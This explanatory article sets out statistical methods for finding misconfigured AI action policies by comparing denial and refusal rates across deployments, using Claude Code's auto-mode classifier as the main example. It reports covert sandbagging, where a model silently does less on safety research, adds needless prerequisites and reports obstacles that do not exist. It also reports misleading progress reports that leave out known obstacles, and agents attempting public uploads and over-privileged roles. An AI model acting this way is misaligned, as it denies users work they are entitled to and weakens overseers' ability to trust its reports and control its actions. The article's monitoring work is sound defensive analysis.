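# Detecting misconfigured AI policies by comparing denial and refusal rates across deployments

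## How AI actions come to be denied, and how a policy goes wrong

Companies now use AI systems to take actions as well as answer questions. A model such as Anthropic's Claude can edit files, run commands, push code to a shared repository or send an email, often with nobody watching each step. A policy is the set of rules, settings and classifiers that decides whether an attempted action goes ahead. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that here labels each action "allow" or "block". One product usually has many deployments, which are separate installations with their own users, tools and settings. Administrators adapt the policy for each deployment to their own organisation, and some of them introduce a misconfiguration, which is a policy setting that blocks more or less than its owner intended.

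Checking every setting in every deployment by hand is slow, and a setting that looks odd to an outsider may be what its owner wanted. Comparing rates is a faster first step. An action's denial rate in one deployment is the number of times the policy stopped it divided by the number of times the AI system attempted it, over a stated period. If most deployments have a working policy and use the system in similar ways, a deployment whose rate is far from the rest is worth checking. The cause may be misconfiguration, but it may also be unusual users, a new and legitimate kind of work, an attacker or a fault in the logs. Researchers have published little on this exact task for AI systems, so most of the methods come from statistics, the comparison of hospitals and research on computer configuration.

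### The path of one action

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, shows how the parts of a policy fit together. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the tool used to ask its user to approve every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such prompts, which suggests that many people click through without reading. Auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, hands most of these decisions to a classifier.

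Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to copy a finished build of a program to the company's cloud storage. Before Claude Code attempts the copy, the model or any safety classifier in front of it can decline the request, which is a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* treats a refusal as one way a response can end, distinct from an error in processing the request. Anthropic notes that the server sends a refusal with status code 200, which ordinary web monitoring counts as a success. With Claude Fable 5, a classifier's block and the model's own refusal carry the same label, but a separate field names the classifier responsible. A request that ends at this point produces no attempted action, so it appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the denial rate.

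If the model goes ahead, it writes a command, and Claude Code checks that command against fixed rules. It checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic warns that a more specific rule gets no priority. So a company that denies every command beginning with `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, also blocks the harmless `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files, even if another rule explicitly allows it.

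Fixed rules can also restrict a model without producing any denials. A deny rule that covers only certain commands leaves the tool available, and each blocked attempt counts as a denial. A deny rule that names the whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the model never tries to use it. Under this strictest setting, there are no attempts from which to calculate a denial rate for the tool.

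Where no fixed rule applies, Claude Code lets most read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory run without further checks. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as having two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second, slower stage runs only if the filter flags the action. It reasons through the same input in writing and decides again, which clears many harmless actions that the filter would have stopped. Anthropic has since changed the model behind the classifier and moved much of the checking to its own servers, so two deployments on different versions may not have the same classifier.

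The classifier receives the user's messages and the model's commands, but not the model's explanations, which could mislead it, or the output of tools, where an attacker might plant instructions. The user's wording therefore affects its decisions. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but a request to force-push a named branch does. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier also blocks pushes that the default rules would have allowed. Two companies with identical settings can have somewhat different denial rates because their developers write different instructions.

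Once the policy allows the copy, the storage service may still reject an expired password, or the model may have written the command in the wrong format. An allowed action that does not complete is a failure. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Errors* separates tool errors, which the model can read and correct, from protocol errors, which never reach the model. Malformed arguments have not fit clearly into either group, and the protocol's proposal 1303 classifies them all as tool errors.

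A failure can also lead to a denial. When Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action rather than run it unreviewed. Anthropic lists a company's own network gateway cutting responses short as one cause. In that case, no rule matched and no setting in the policy is wrong. A request for approval can become a denial too. An automated run has no user to approve an action, and in `dontAsk` mode Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise have prompted the user, unless an installed extension approves it.

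When the classifier denies an action, the model receives the reason and looks for another way to finish the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. One wrong setting can therefore produce several denials within minutes, all from the same task.

### Two ways to misconfigure auto mode

Part of the classifier's instructions is the same for every organisation. Each organisation can also add to four lists, written in ordinary English. The `environment` list describes the organisation and names the repositories, internet domains and storage it trusts. The `soft_deny` list holds actions to block unless the user has clearly asked for them, and the `allow` list holds exceptions to these blocks. The `hard_deny` list holds actions to block whatever the user says.

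Most organisations need to fill in only `environment`, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, and leaving it empty is the easiest mistake to make. By default, the classifier trusts the working directory and the remote repositories already attached to it. It treats every other destination as external, and so as a place where someone might be sending stolen data. If nobody has listed the company's storage, the classifier can't distinguish the developer's request to copy a build there from an attempt to steal internal files. The developer may not be able to clear the block by insisting, because Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, the sending of internal data to outsiders. Adding the storage to `environment` solves the problem. Anthropic advises that repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, and Claude Code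 offers to draft the missing entries after several blocks.

A policy can also become too permissive because of one missing string. Each of the four lists comes with built-in entries, and an administrator who adds a rule has to include the literal string `"$defaults"` to keep them. If an administrator writes a `soft_deny` list containing only a rule against database migrations on Fridays, the new rule works, but the list replaces every built-in soft block, including those on force-pushes, production deployments and running code straight from the internet. The same mistake in `hard_deny` removes the built-in rule against data exfiltration. Denials fall, and developers have little reason to complain because fewer of their actions are blocked.

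The omission can also raise the denial rate. If the administrator leaves `"$defaults"` out of the `allow` list, the built-in exceptions disappear, and the classifier blocks routine actions that those exceptions used to clear. Claude Code's settings screen inserts the string when a user adds the first rule to one of the three rule lists, so the risk is greatest in files that people edit by hand. A central administrator may send one such file to every developer in the company.

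### Other kinds of misconfiguration

The simplest misconfiguration is a missing entry, and the Claude Code documentation describes several others. Each kind can raise or lower the denial rate, depending on which setting it affects.

| Kind | How it can raise the rate | How it can lower the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | The trusted list omits the company's own storage | A block list omits `"$defaults"` |
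| Wrong scope | The trusted list sits in a project file that the classifier ignores | A rule meant to protect a project's `/secrets` folder sits in a user's personal settings, where the path leads to another folder |
| Stale rule | The trusted list names a code host that the company has left, and not the new one | The trusted list still names storage that the company no longer controls |
| Wrong version | A version before 2.1.211 permits pushes to fewer branches | A version before 2.1.195 lacks the built-in rule against bypassing an internal package registry |
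| Policy not loaded | The list of trusted destinations never reaches the machine | The organisation's block rules never reach the machine |

Some of these faults appear without anyone editing a setting. Until version 2.1.207, the classifier read trusted destinations from a local settings file inside the project folder. Anthropic stopped this because a repository could include such a file and so grant itself permissions. A team that had kept its trusted list there would have seen more denials from the day of the update. A configuration can also become outdated. The setup assistant in Claude Code writes a copy of the built-in environment entries instead of `"$defaults"`, and an organisation that keeps this copy does not get Anthropic's later changes to them.

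Policies that fail to load are harder to notice, because the file an administrator inspects may be correct. An organisation can deliver its policy from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. When several of these sources are present, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked one and ignores the others, apart from certain keys. Anthropic states that no warning appears, although a status command lists the skipped sources. An administrator who sets a single option in the online console can therefore make Claude Code ignore most of a long policy file. Anthropic also explains that if the server's policy fails to download, a machine with an older copy keeps using it, while a machine that has never downloaded the policy by default starts the session without it.

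A mistake in a deny list can increase denials, which can mislead whoever has to find the cause. When Claude Code cannot read one entry in a centrally managed `soft_deny` or `hard_deny` list, it withholds the `allow` and `environment` lists until someone repairs the fault. This is a precaution to keep permissions from applying without the restrictions written beside them. As a result, a typing mistake in a deny list can make Claude Code treat the company's own storage as external, and the denials will draw attention to the storage instead of the list.

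### Why a denial rate is not an error rate

A policy makes an error when it stops an action its owner would have wanted, or permits one its owner would have wanted stopped. Many denials are correct, and a policy that allowed the following two actions would have been worse. Inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode denied it. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

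The relation is easy to write down. Let *h* be the share of attempts that the policy ought to stop, *c* the share of those that it does stop, and *f* the share of acceptable attempts that it stops by mistake. Then

denial rate = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*.

Three different deployments can all have a denial rate of 2%. In one, 2% of attempts are harmful and the policy stops exactly those, so it makes no errors. In another, no attempt is harmful and the policy stops 2% of ordinary work, so every denial is an error. In a third, 10% of attempts are harmful and the policy stops a fifth of them. Every denial is correct, but the policy allows the remaining harmful attempts, which are 8% of the total. Anthropic's tests of its auto mode classifier found that it both denied ordinary work and allowed harmful actions.

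Comparing deployments helps only to the extent that *h* is similar across them, and often it is not. A team that manages production servers attempts more dangerous actions than a team that writes documentation. Owners also want different things. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. That deployment might have a much higher denial rate for sending email than deployments at other companies, even though its policy is working as intended.

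The same article reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial, which the team there took as evidence that the classifier was useful. The figure alone cannot show this, because it would be the same if half of the denials were mistakes. An engineer's remark that the blocks "made sense" is more relevant, although it is one person's experience in an article on the vendor's own website. To judge whether a denial was right, someone has to look at the action and know what the owner intended.

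### Four deployments from an example fleet

In an invented example, a fleet has 400 deployments of one coding assistant. Across the fleet, the policy denies 2% of attempts to push code to a remote repository. Four deployments have the following counts for the same period.

| Deployment | Attempts | Denials | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| B | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| C | 10,000 | 260 | 2.6% |
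| D | 300 | 18 | 6% |

If we look for a misconfigured policy by ranking the deployments by denial rate, A and B tie for first. But B had only three denials, and one fewer would have lowered its rate to 10%. D made as many attempts as A, and its denial rate is three times the fleet's. C's rate looks almost normal, but C had 60 more denials than it would have had at a rate of 2%.

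## Recording denials so that deployments can be compared

The counts for deployments A to D are comparable only if all four record the same events in the same way. Whoever monitors the fleet needs one record for every attempted action, including the allowed ones, because those make up most of the denominator. The record for one of A's denied pushes might look like this.

| Field | Example | Use |
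|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A | Separates one installation's counts from another's |
| Action | Push code | Keeps risky actions apart from routine ones |
| Decision | Deny | Supplies the numerator |
| Rule or category | Classifier: external destination | Groups denials that may share a cause |
| Policy version | 7c1e | Dates any change in the settings |
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5 | Separates a change of model from a change of policy |
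| Session | 8f21 | Links retries of the same task |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42 | Aligns the periods under comparison |
| Enforced | Yes | Separates real blocks from shadow mode |
| Outcome | Did not run | Separates denials from failures |

The policy version should identify the settings that the machine actually loaded. A version number copied from the company's server would hide cases where the policy never arrived. A hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the loaded settings, avoids this problem because it changes whenever the settings do.

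The model version matters because a developer can change how often its models refuse even when no customer changes any settings. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted two recent models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. If half of a fleet has moved to a new model, the two halves may have different refusal rates for that reason alone.

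The "enforced" field, which is easy to forget, records whether a denial blocked the request. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between AI agents and their tools that checks each request against an organisation's policies. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* shows that an administrator can set this gateway to log its decisions without enforcing them. In that mode, a denial doesn't block the request, so the agent has no reason to retry. When the policy is enforced, one block can lead to several more, so denials from the two kinds of deployment are not equivalent.

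### What logging standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software sends to monitoring systems. A span is its record of one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardizes the names of several of the fields above, including the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, the reason it stopped and the type of any error. The conversation identifier is required only when one is available, and the stop reason is recommended but not required. None of the fields listed for a model call records a policy's decision.

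These conventions still have the status "Development", so the names they define may change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project now maintains them in a separate repository. The project has also told makers of existing logging tools to keep using the older version by default until a user opts in to the latest. Data pooled from many deployments may therefore contain the same information under different names.

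Microsoft's extension for recording policy decisions defines a span for each guardrail, an automatic check on what goes into or comes out of an AI system. The span holds an allow or deny decision and, optionally, a reason, and it is nested under the span of the operation that the guardrail protects. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* adds optional fields for the identifier, name and version of the policy behind a finding, so a deployment can follow the format and still omit the policy version. Several guardrails can also check one operation. If two of them deny the same email, counting guardrail spans gives two denials for one attempt, so it is safer to count the denied operations.

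Cloud platforms provide some of these counts. AWS sends metrics and spans for AgentCore's policy component to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, and keeps audit logs of policy decisions. Analysts still have to check which requests the denominator includes. AWS's *Setting up CloudWatch metrics and alarms*, written while AgentCore was in preview, defines an invocation as any call to the gateway, regardless of the response, including requests that only list the available tools. If an agent lists its tools before each of 100 tool calls and the policy denies four of those tool calls, dividing by all invocations gives a denial rate of 2% instead of 4%.

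The denial rate also depends on which decisions a system can make. A deployment that can flag a doubtful action will tend to have a lower denial rate than one that can only allow or deny it. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) extends OpenTelemetry with four decisions: allow, deny, flag and quarantine. Pathak and Jain tested a prototype on a small e-commerce system run by five agents. When they limited it to allow and deny, the share of legitimate operations that it wrongly acted on rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because borderline cases became denials.

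Records can also go missing. Pathak and Jain first tried to detect missing events by setting a threshold on event counts, which caught only 71% of omissions because legitimate agents often work in bursts. A statistical model of the normal order of events caught 92.3%. A sudden fall in a deployment's recorded attempts is therefore weak evidence that its logging has broken.

### Refusals that look like successes

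Refusals are harder to count than denials. Anthropic's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) returns refusals with status code 200, like any successful response, so an ordinary error monitor may miss all of them. OpenTelemetry requires an error type only when an operation ends in an error, so a refusal can leave that field empty. The API marks each refusal with the stop reason `refusal`, but a logging tool may not have kept it.

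Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five named values for the field that gives the cause of a refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. The field can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal and permanent value, so refusals without a category need their own group. The June 2026 version of the document covered only Claude Fable 5 and had four categories, without general harms. By November, six models could return these refusals. A deployment's count for general harms could therefore have risen from zero over those months without any change in its users or policy.

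A fallback can hide a refusal. Customers can ask the API to retry a refused request on another model, and if that model answers, the response has an ordinary stop reason. The refusal appears only in a block that marks the handoff and in `usage.iterations`, a list of every attempt, so a log that keeps only the main fields records a success. Checking whether the answering model differs from the requested one is not a reliable way to detect a fallback, because a request for `gpt-4` may come back labelled `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version of the same model.

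After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, on a best-effort basis. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Suppose the original model refuses the first turn of a ten-turn conversation, and the fallback model answers that turn and the other nine. Refusals then make up 10% of the turns, the fallback model answers 100% of the turns, and the original model refuses 100% of the requests it receives. All three figures are correct, but a comparison has to use the same one for every deployment. The share of conversations with at least one refusal depends least on routing.

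Load also affects the number of visible refusals. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API skips the retry and returns the refusal, so a busy deployment can have more visible refusals than a quiet one with the same policy. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback. Billing records don't give a complete count either, because Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output in only three of the five categories.

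### Rates per action and per session

Two published figures for auto mode look inconsistent until we compare their units. Anthropic ran the full system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The fast first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts contained a denial. A session contains many actions, and each is another chance for a denial. If every checked action has the same independent chance *p* of a denial, the chance of at least one denial in a session with *n* checked actions is

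1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.4% and *n* = 25, this is 1 − 0.996^25, or 9.5%. A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250 could produce a figure like Gusto's without blocking anything harmful. But we can't conclude that Gusto's denials were mistakes, because its figure includes correct denials and we don't know how many actions were checked in its sessions.

Session length strongly affects the share of sessions that contain a denial. At the same 0.4% rate per action, about 2% of sessions with five checked actions would contain a denial, compared with 33% of sessions with 100. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who works in sessions of about twenty minutes, and an agent at Nuro, a self-driving company, that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The overnight session is much more likely to contain a denial even if both have the same policy, so it is usually fairer to compare deployments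 by their rate per action.

A rate per action still depends on which actions are logged. Suppose two deployments each have 1,000 attempted pushes, and the policy denies 20 in each. In one deployment, a fixed rule allows 600 of the pushes before they reach the classifier. If the log contains only the classifier's decisions, that deployment has a denial rate of 20 in 400, or 5%, while the other has 2%. Logging every attempt gives 2% for both.

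Analysts also need a rule for commands that do several things. Anthropic's classifier treats commands joined by `&&` as one action, so a model that tests, commits and pushes code in a single line makes one attempt instead of the three it would make on separate lines. If the log lists the whole line under its first command, a denied push will appear as a denied test. One solution is to give the line a single identifier and label its record with every action in the line. The classifier can also block the model from handing part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works under it. These denials need their own action type because no ordinary action has taken place at that point.

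### Repeated denials within a session

Deployment A had 45 denials in 300 attempts to push code. Auto mode pauses after twenty denials in one session, or ends the run if no user is present, so A's denials could come from as few as three sessions, with 20, 20 and 5 denials. They could also come from 15 sessions that each stopped after three denials in a row, or from 45 sessions with one denial each. The last case would affect far more of A's work.

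Analysts can reduce the problem by merging retries, so that repeated attempts at the same action on the same target within a session count once. If A's 45 denials were retries of three pushes, merging them removes 42 attempts and 42 denials. A then has 3 denials in 258 attempts, and its rate falls from 15% to 1.2%. The fleet's rate of 2% would also fall, so the analyst has to apply the rule to every deployment before comparing them.

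Merging can miss a retry because the model may try a different action after a denial. For example, if the policy denies an upload to cloud storage, the model might try to email the file, and a second denial would appear under a different action. An analyst can use the session identifier to connect the two denials.

Even with retries left in, the analyst can correct for the similarity of attempts within a session. Survey statisticians divide the number of observations by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per session and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same session. If A's 300 attempts came from 100 sessions of three attempts each and *ρ* was 0.5, the design effect would be 2, and A's data would be about as informative as 150 independent attempts.

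### Recognising refusals in ordinary text

A model can also decline in ordinary prose, with nothing in the response's other fields to mark the refusal. The cheapest way to find these refusals is phrase matching, which searches for strings such as "I can't help with". It misses refusals that politely change the subject, and it wrongly flags "I can't help with the failing test until you install the package". Alternatively, a second model, the judge, can read each request and response and decide whether the response was a refusal. This handles varied wording better, but an update to the judge can change its errors, so the log should include the judge's version.

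Two numbers describe the accuracy of either method. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it flags, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true refusal rate is *r*, then

observed rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and a deployment's true refusal rate is 2%. The judge flags 1.8% of all responses correctly and 1.96% wrongly, for an observed rate of 3.76%. More than half of the refusals it reports are not refusals. Solving the equation for *r* gives the standard correction:

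*r* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 2%. The correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The errors also make deployments look more alike than they are. A deployment with a true rate of 6% would have an observed rate of 7.28%. That is less than twice the 3.76% observed for the deployment above, even though the true rate is three times as high.

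A small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. Suppose someone reads 500 responses that are not refusals and finds that the judge wrongly flagged 10 of them. The estimated specificity is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96.4% to 98.9%. Over that interval, an observed rate of 3.76% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. The difference between two deployments is much less affected by this uncertainty if the judge is equally accurate on both, because the wrong flags largely cancel out. The analyst only has to divide the observed difference by 0.88 to correct it.

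Equal accuracy is a strong assumption. If the judge's specificity falls to 95% in a deployment whose users write in another language, a true refusal rate of 2% gives an observed rate of 6.7%. A correction that uses the fleet's specificity of 98% only lowers this to 5.3%, so the deployment looks like an outlier because of the judge's errors. Hand-labelling a small sample in each language or kind of work would reveal the problem.

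### Unwillingness that appears as failure

A model can be unwilling to do a task without producing a denial or a refusal. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, found that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did less work on some tasks without telling the user. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers had noticed the model adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

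To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from a Chinese technology site, the researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The researchers then removed several kinds of session cumulatively, one kind at a time.

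| Sessions removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Those in which the model's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Those in which its reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Explicit refusals account for little of the gap, so a monitor that counted only refusals would catch some of the lost work but miss most of it. In OpenAI employees' everyday use, Astra openly refused 1.63% of safety research requests and 0.56% of capabilities requests. It silently withheld help in at least 0.25% and 0.11% of them, respectively. The figures for silent withholding count only cases in which the model's reasoning contained the decision to withhold, so the true figures may be higher.

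The study covers one model and one kind of work, and did not establish the cause. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and regards excessive caution as the simplest explanation. The gap grew by 50% when the researchers added an instruction to be careful. An administrator who adds a similar instruction to a deployment might therefore reduce the amount of work it completes without increasing the number of denials.

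The event record therefore needs an outcome for allowed actions and, where possible, for the task as a whole. The outcome should come from an independent check, such as whether the tests pass or the file exists, rather than the model's own summary. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A high failure rate may reflect unwillingness or another cause, such as an expired password. Trying another model can help identify which. One OpenAI project on model sabotage made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly after the researchers switched models.

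### Who can pool the counts

An AI provider, a gateway operator and a large customer can each compare deployments, but they hold different parts of the record. A provider such as Anthropic can count refusals and classifier decisions across many customers, but it may have no separate record of denials caused by fixed rules, which run on the user's machine. A gateway operator can record its own policy engine's decisions on all traffic through the gateway, but it can't record commands that an agent runs locally. A large customer can join all of these logs, though it has fewer deployments to compare. Gusto, for example, routes its agents' traffic to external tools through its own proxy, which applies checks before auto mode does, so a complete count of its denials would have to include those from both the proxy and auto mode.

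Comparing rates does not require collecting prompts or files. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data, and Microsoft's guardrail spans also omit content by default. Sticky routing needs even less data, since Anthropic stores only a hash of the conversation and the name of the model that answered, for about an hour and within one organisation. Human review of sampled denials does require content, so it may need separate permission.

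A company's right to pool the data it can access depends on its contracts, which may allow it to process a customer's records to run the service but not to compare that customer with others. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Agents using CloudWatch Metrics* describes how customers can opt out of having their data used to improve CloudWatch. Any provider that offers a similar choice will lose some deployments from its comparison. If banks and hospitals opt out more often than other customers, the fleet's average will represent them poorly.

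A company can merge retries and check a judge's labels against the text only while it still has the individual events, so it needs to do both before retention limits require it to delete them. Before deletion, it can also save daily totals for each combination of deployment, action, policy version and model version. These should count attempts, denials, sessions with an attempt and sessions with a denial, both before and after merging retries.

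Totals can still reveal confidential information. In a group of three companies, any one of them can subtract its own count from the group's and learn the combined count of the other two. A common precaution is to withhold small counts, but withholding every count below five would hide deployment B's three denials. Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a count to conceal whether any one session contributed to it. The more a single session can add to the count, the more noise is needed. At a typical setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if each session counts at most once. If a session can add up to twenty denials, the standard deviation rises to about 28, which would make deployment A's count of 45 almost useless.

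## Building the shared baseline

A shared baseline is the rate an analyst expects for an action after looking at many deployments together, such as the example fleet's 2% denial rate for pushing code. A simple average makes a poor baseline if the deployments do different work, and it can include the misconfigured deployments the analyst wants to find.

### Choosing the peer group

A peer group is a set of deployments similar enough to compare. They should attempt the same action with the same kind of tool, and run the same model and the same release of the policy's built-in rules. Grouping by release is better than grouping by the hash of the loaded settings. Most administrators change at least one setting, so grouping by hash would leave many deployments with no peers.

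Deployments that share a baseline also need to have similar uses, because one classifier's denial rate can vary widely with the subject of the requests. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, agents that look up documents and agents that write code normally behave so differently that a generic threshold produces either false alarms or missed detections.

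Each added requirement makes the group smaller. If the 400 deployments use three models, four policy releases and five kinds of work, there are 60 possible groups, with fewer than seven deployments each on average. Suppose every deployment made 300 attempts and their denial rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The standard error is then 0.08 points for the average over all 400 deployments, but 0.6 points for the average over seven. A group whose true rate is 2% could therefore show a rate of 1% or 3%.

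Existing comparison schemes use fairly broad groups. CMS, the agency that runs the US public insurance scheme Medicare, sorts hospitals into five groups by their share of low-income patients (*Impact File User Guide*, 2017). It then judges each hospital against its group's median. Google's *Peer benchmark groups in Play Console* explains how developers can compare their apps with similar ones. Google puts at least 100 apps in each ready-made group, partly so that nobody can identify a single app's data. With the same minimum, the example fleet could have at most four groups.

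One large member can dominate a narrow comparison group. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared ADHD drugs mainly with one another, and methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the comparison pool. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis against reports on all children's medicines, and methylphenidate still showed no strong side-effect signal. An analyst can likewise calculate a narrow and a wide baseline for deployments and look more closely wherever the two differ.

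The choice of group also limits which faults the comparison can find. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) advised Medicare against giving each type of hospital its own standard. If urban hospitals are compared only with each other, the results can't show that rural hospitals do worse. Similarly, if a reseller installs the same faulty template for all its banking customers, each bank will look normal compared with the others.

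### Adjusting for the mix of requests

Instead of dividing the fleet into ever smaller groups, the analyst can keep a broad group and calculate how many denials each deployment should have had, given its requests. Suppose there are two types of push. Routine pushes go to the company's own repositories, and external pushes go anywhere else. Across the fleet, the policy denies 1% of routine pushes and 11% of external ones. For each deployment,

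expected denials = sum over request types of (attempts of that type × the fleet's denial rate for that type).

| Deployment | Routine pushes | External pushes | Expected denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fleet's average mix | 270 | 30 | 2.7 + 3.3 = 6 |
| D | 150 | 150 | 1.5 + 16.5 = 18 |

Deployment D had 18 denials. Its mix of requests fully accounts for its 6% denial rate, so D is not anomalous. If A has the average mix, the analyst would expect 6 denials, but A had 45, which is 7.5 times as many.

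Health researchers call this calculation indirect standardization. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes its use in Dutch hospitals. Models fitted to about four million admissions estimate each patient's probability of death from age, diagnosis, urgency and other characteristics. The sum of these probabilities is the hospital's expected number of deaths. Analysts can fit the same kind of model, a logistic regression, to attempted actions when there are too many request types for a table.

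A policy can be faulty even when its total denials match the expected number. D would also have 18 denials if its policy had stopped 18 routine pushes and no external ones, although the expected number for routine pushes is only 1.5. Comparing observed and expected denials for each type, as well as in total, can reveal such faults.

The ratios of two deployments with different mixes are not strictly comparable either. In an example from Pouw and colleagues, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die at each of two hospitals, while the expected national rates are 6% and 2%. A score of 100 means as many deaths as expected. The hospital with mostly non-urgent patients scores 136 and the one with mostly urgent patients scores 61, although any given patient has the same chance of dying in either.

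The same thing can happen with denials. If a fault doubles the denial rate for external pushes to 22%, a deployment with the average mix will have about 9.3 denials instead of 6, a ratio of 1.55. With D's mix, the same fault gives 34.5 instead of 18, a ratio of 1.92. Direct standardization, which applies each deployment's own rates to one common mix, gives both deployments the same result. But it requires enough attempts of every type, and a deployment as small as B might have only two external pushes.

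In the real Dutch data, the distortion was minor. When Pouw and colleagues gave all 61 hospitals the same share of urgent patients, no hospital's ratio changed by more than 5.5%, and the same hospitals remained outliers. But the share of urgent patients ranged only from 38% to 76%. AI deployments can differ more, since some may never push to an external repository.

### Adjusting away the fault

Some adjustments hide the problem the analyst is looking for. Ash and colleagues advised Medicare to adjust only for what was true of patients when they arrived. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, strongly predicts death, but poor care in the hospital can cause it. Adjusting for it would raise the expected deaths of a hospital whose own care had caused the shock.

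A log of AI actions can cause the same error. Suppose A's administrator forgot to add the company's code host to the list of trusted destinations, and 270 of A's 300 pushes are actually routine. If the analyst takes the label "external" from the policy's decisions, all 300 pushes count as external. The expected number of denials rises from 6 to 33, and A's ratio falls from 7.5 to 1.4. The request type should therefore come from a source that the policy can't affect, such as the company's register of its own domains.

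Adjusting for settings chosen by an administrator needs similar care. Ash and colleagues point out that statisticians in lawsuits over pay or hiring usually leave out an employee's rank, because the employer may have discriminated in assigning it. A strict permission setting may likewise be a mistake, or it may be deliberate, as when the healthcare manager stopped auto mode from approving messages. The analyst can calculate the baseline with and without adjusting for the setting. If a deployment is unusual only in the unadjusted comparison, the next step is to ask its owner whether the setting is intentional.

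Labels can also mean different things in different places. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* discusses the "constant risk fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a characteristic carries the same risk in every hospital. In a British example, differences in how hospitals recorded other illnesses and admitted patients could explain apparent differences in care. If each company labels its own requests, one may label a contractor's repository external while another labels it routine. Using a single labelling program for the whole fleet removes most of this variation.

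### Estimating a rate from few attempts

Rates still vary by chance after adjusting for the mix. Ash and colleagues describe a hospital that treats only two heart attack patients, so its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Nationally, about 16% of such patients die, and a true rate outside 5% to 25% would be very unlikely in any hospital. The national figures are therefore a better guide to this hospital's true death rate than the outcomes of its two patients.

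The beta-binomial model combines both kinds of information. It assumes that each deployment has its own true denial rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. The number of denials then varies by chance around that rate, as the number of heads does in a series of coin tosses. The beta distribution describes the excess spread, the variation between deployments beyond what chance alone would produce. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*:

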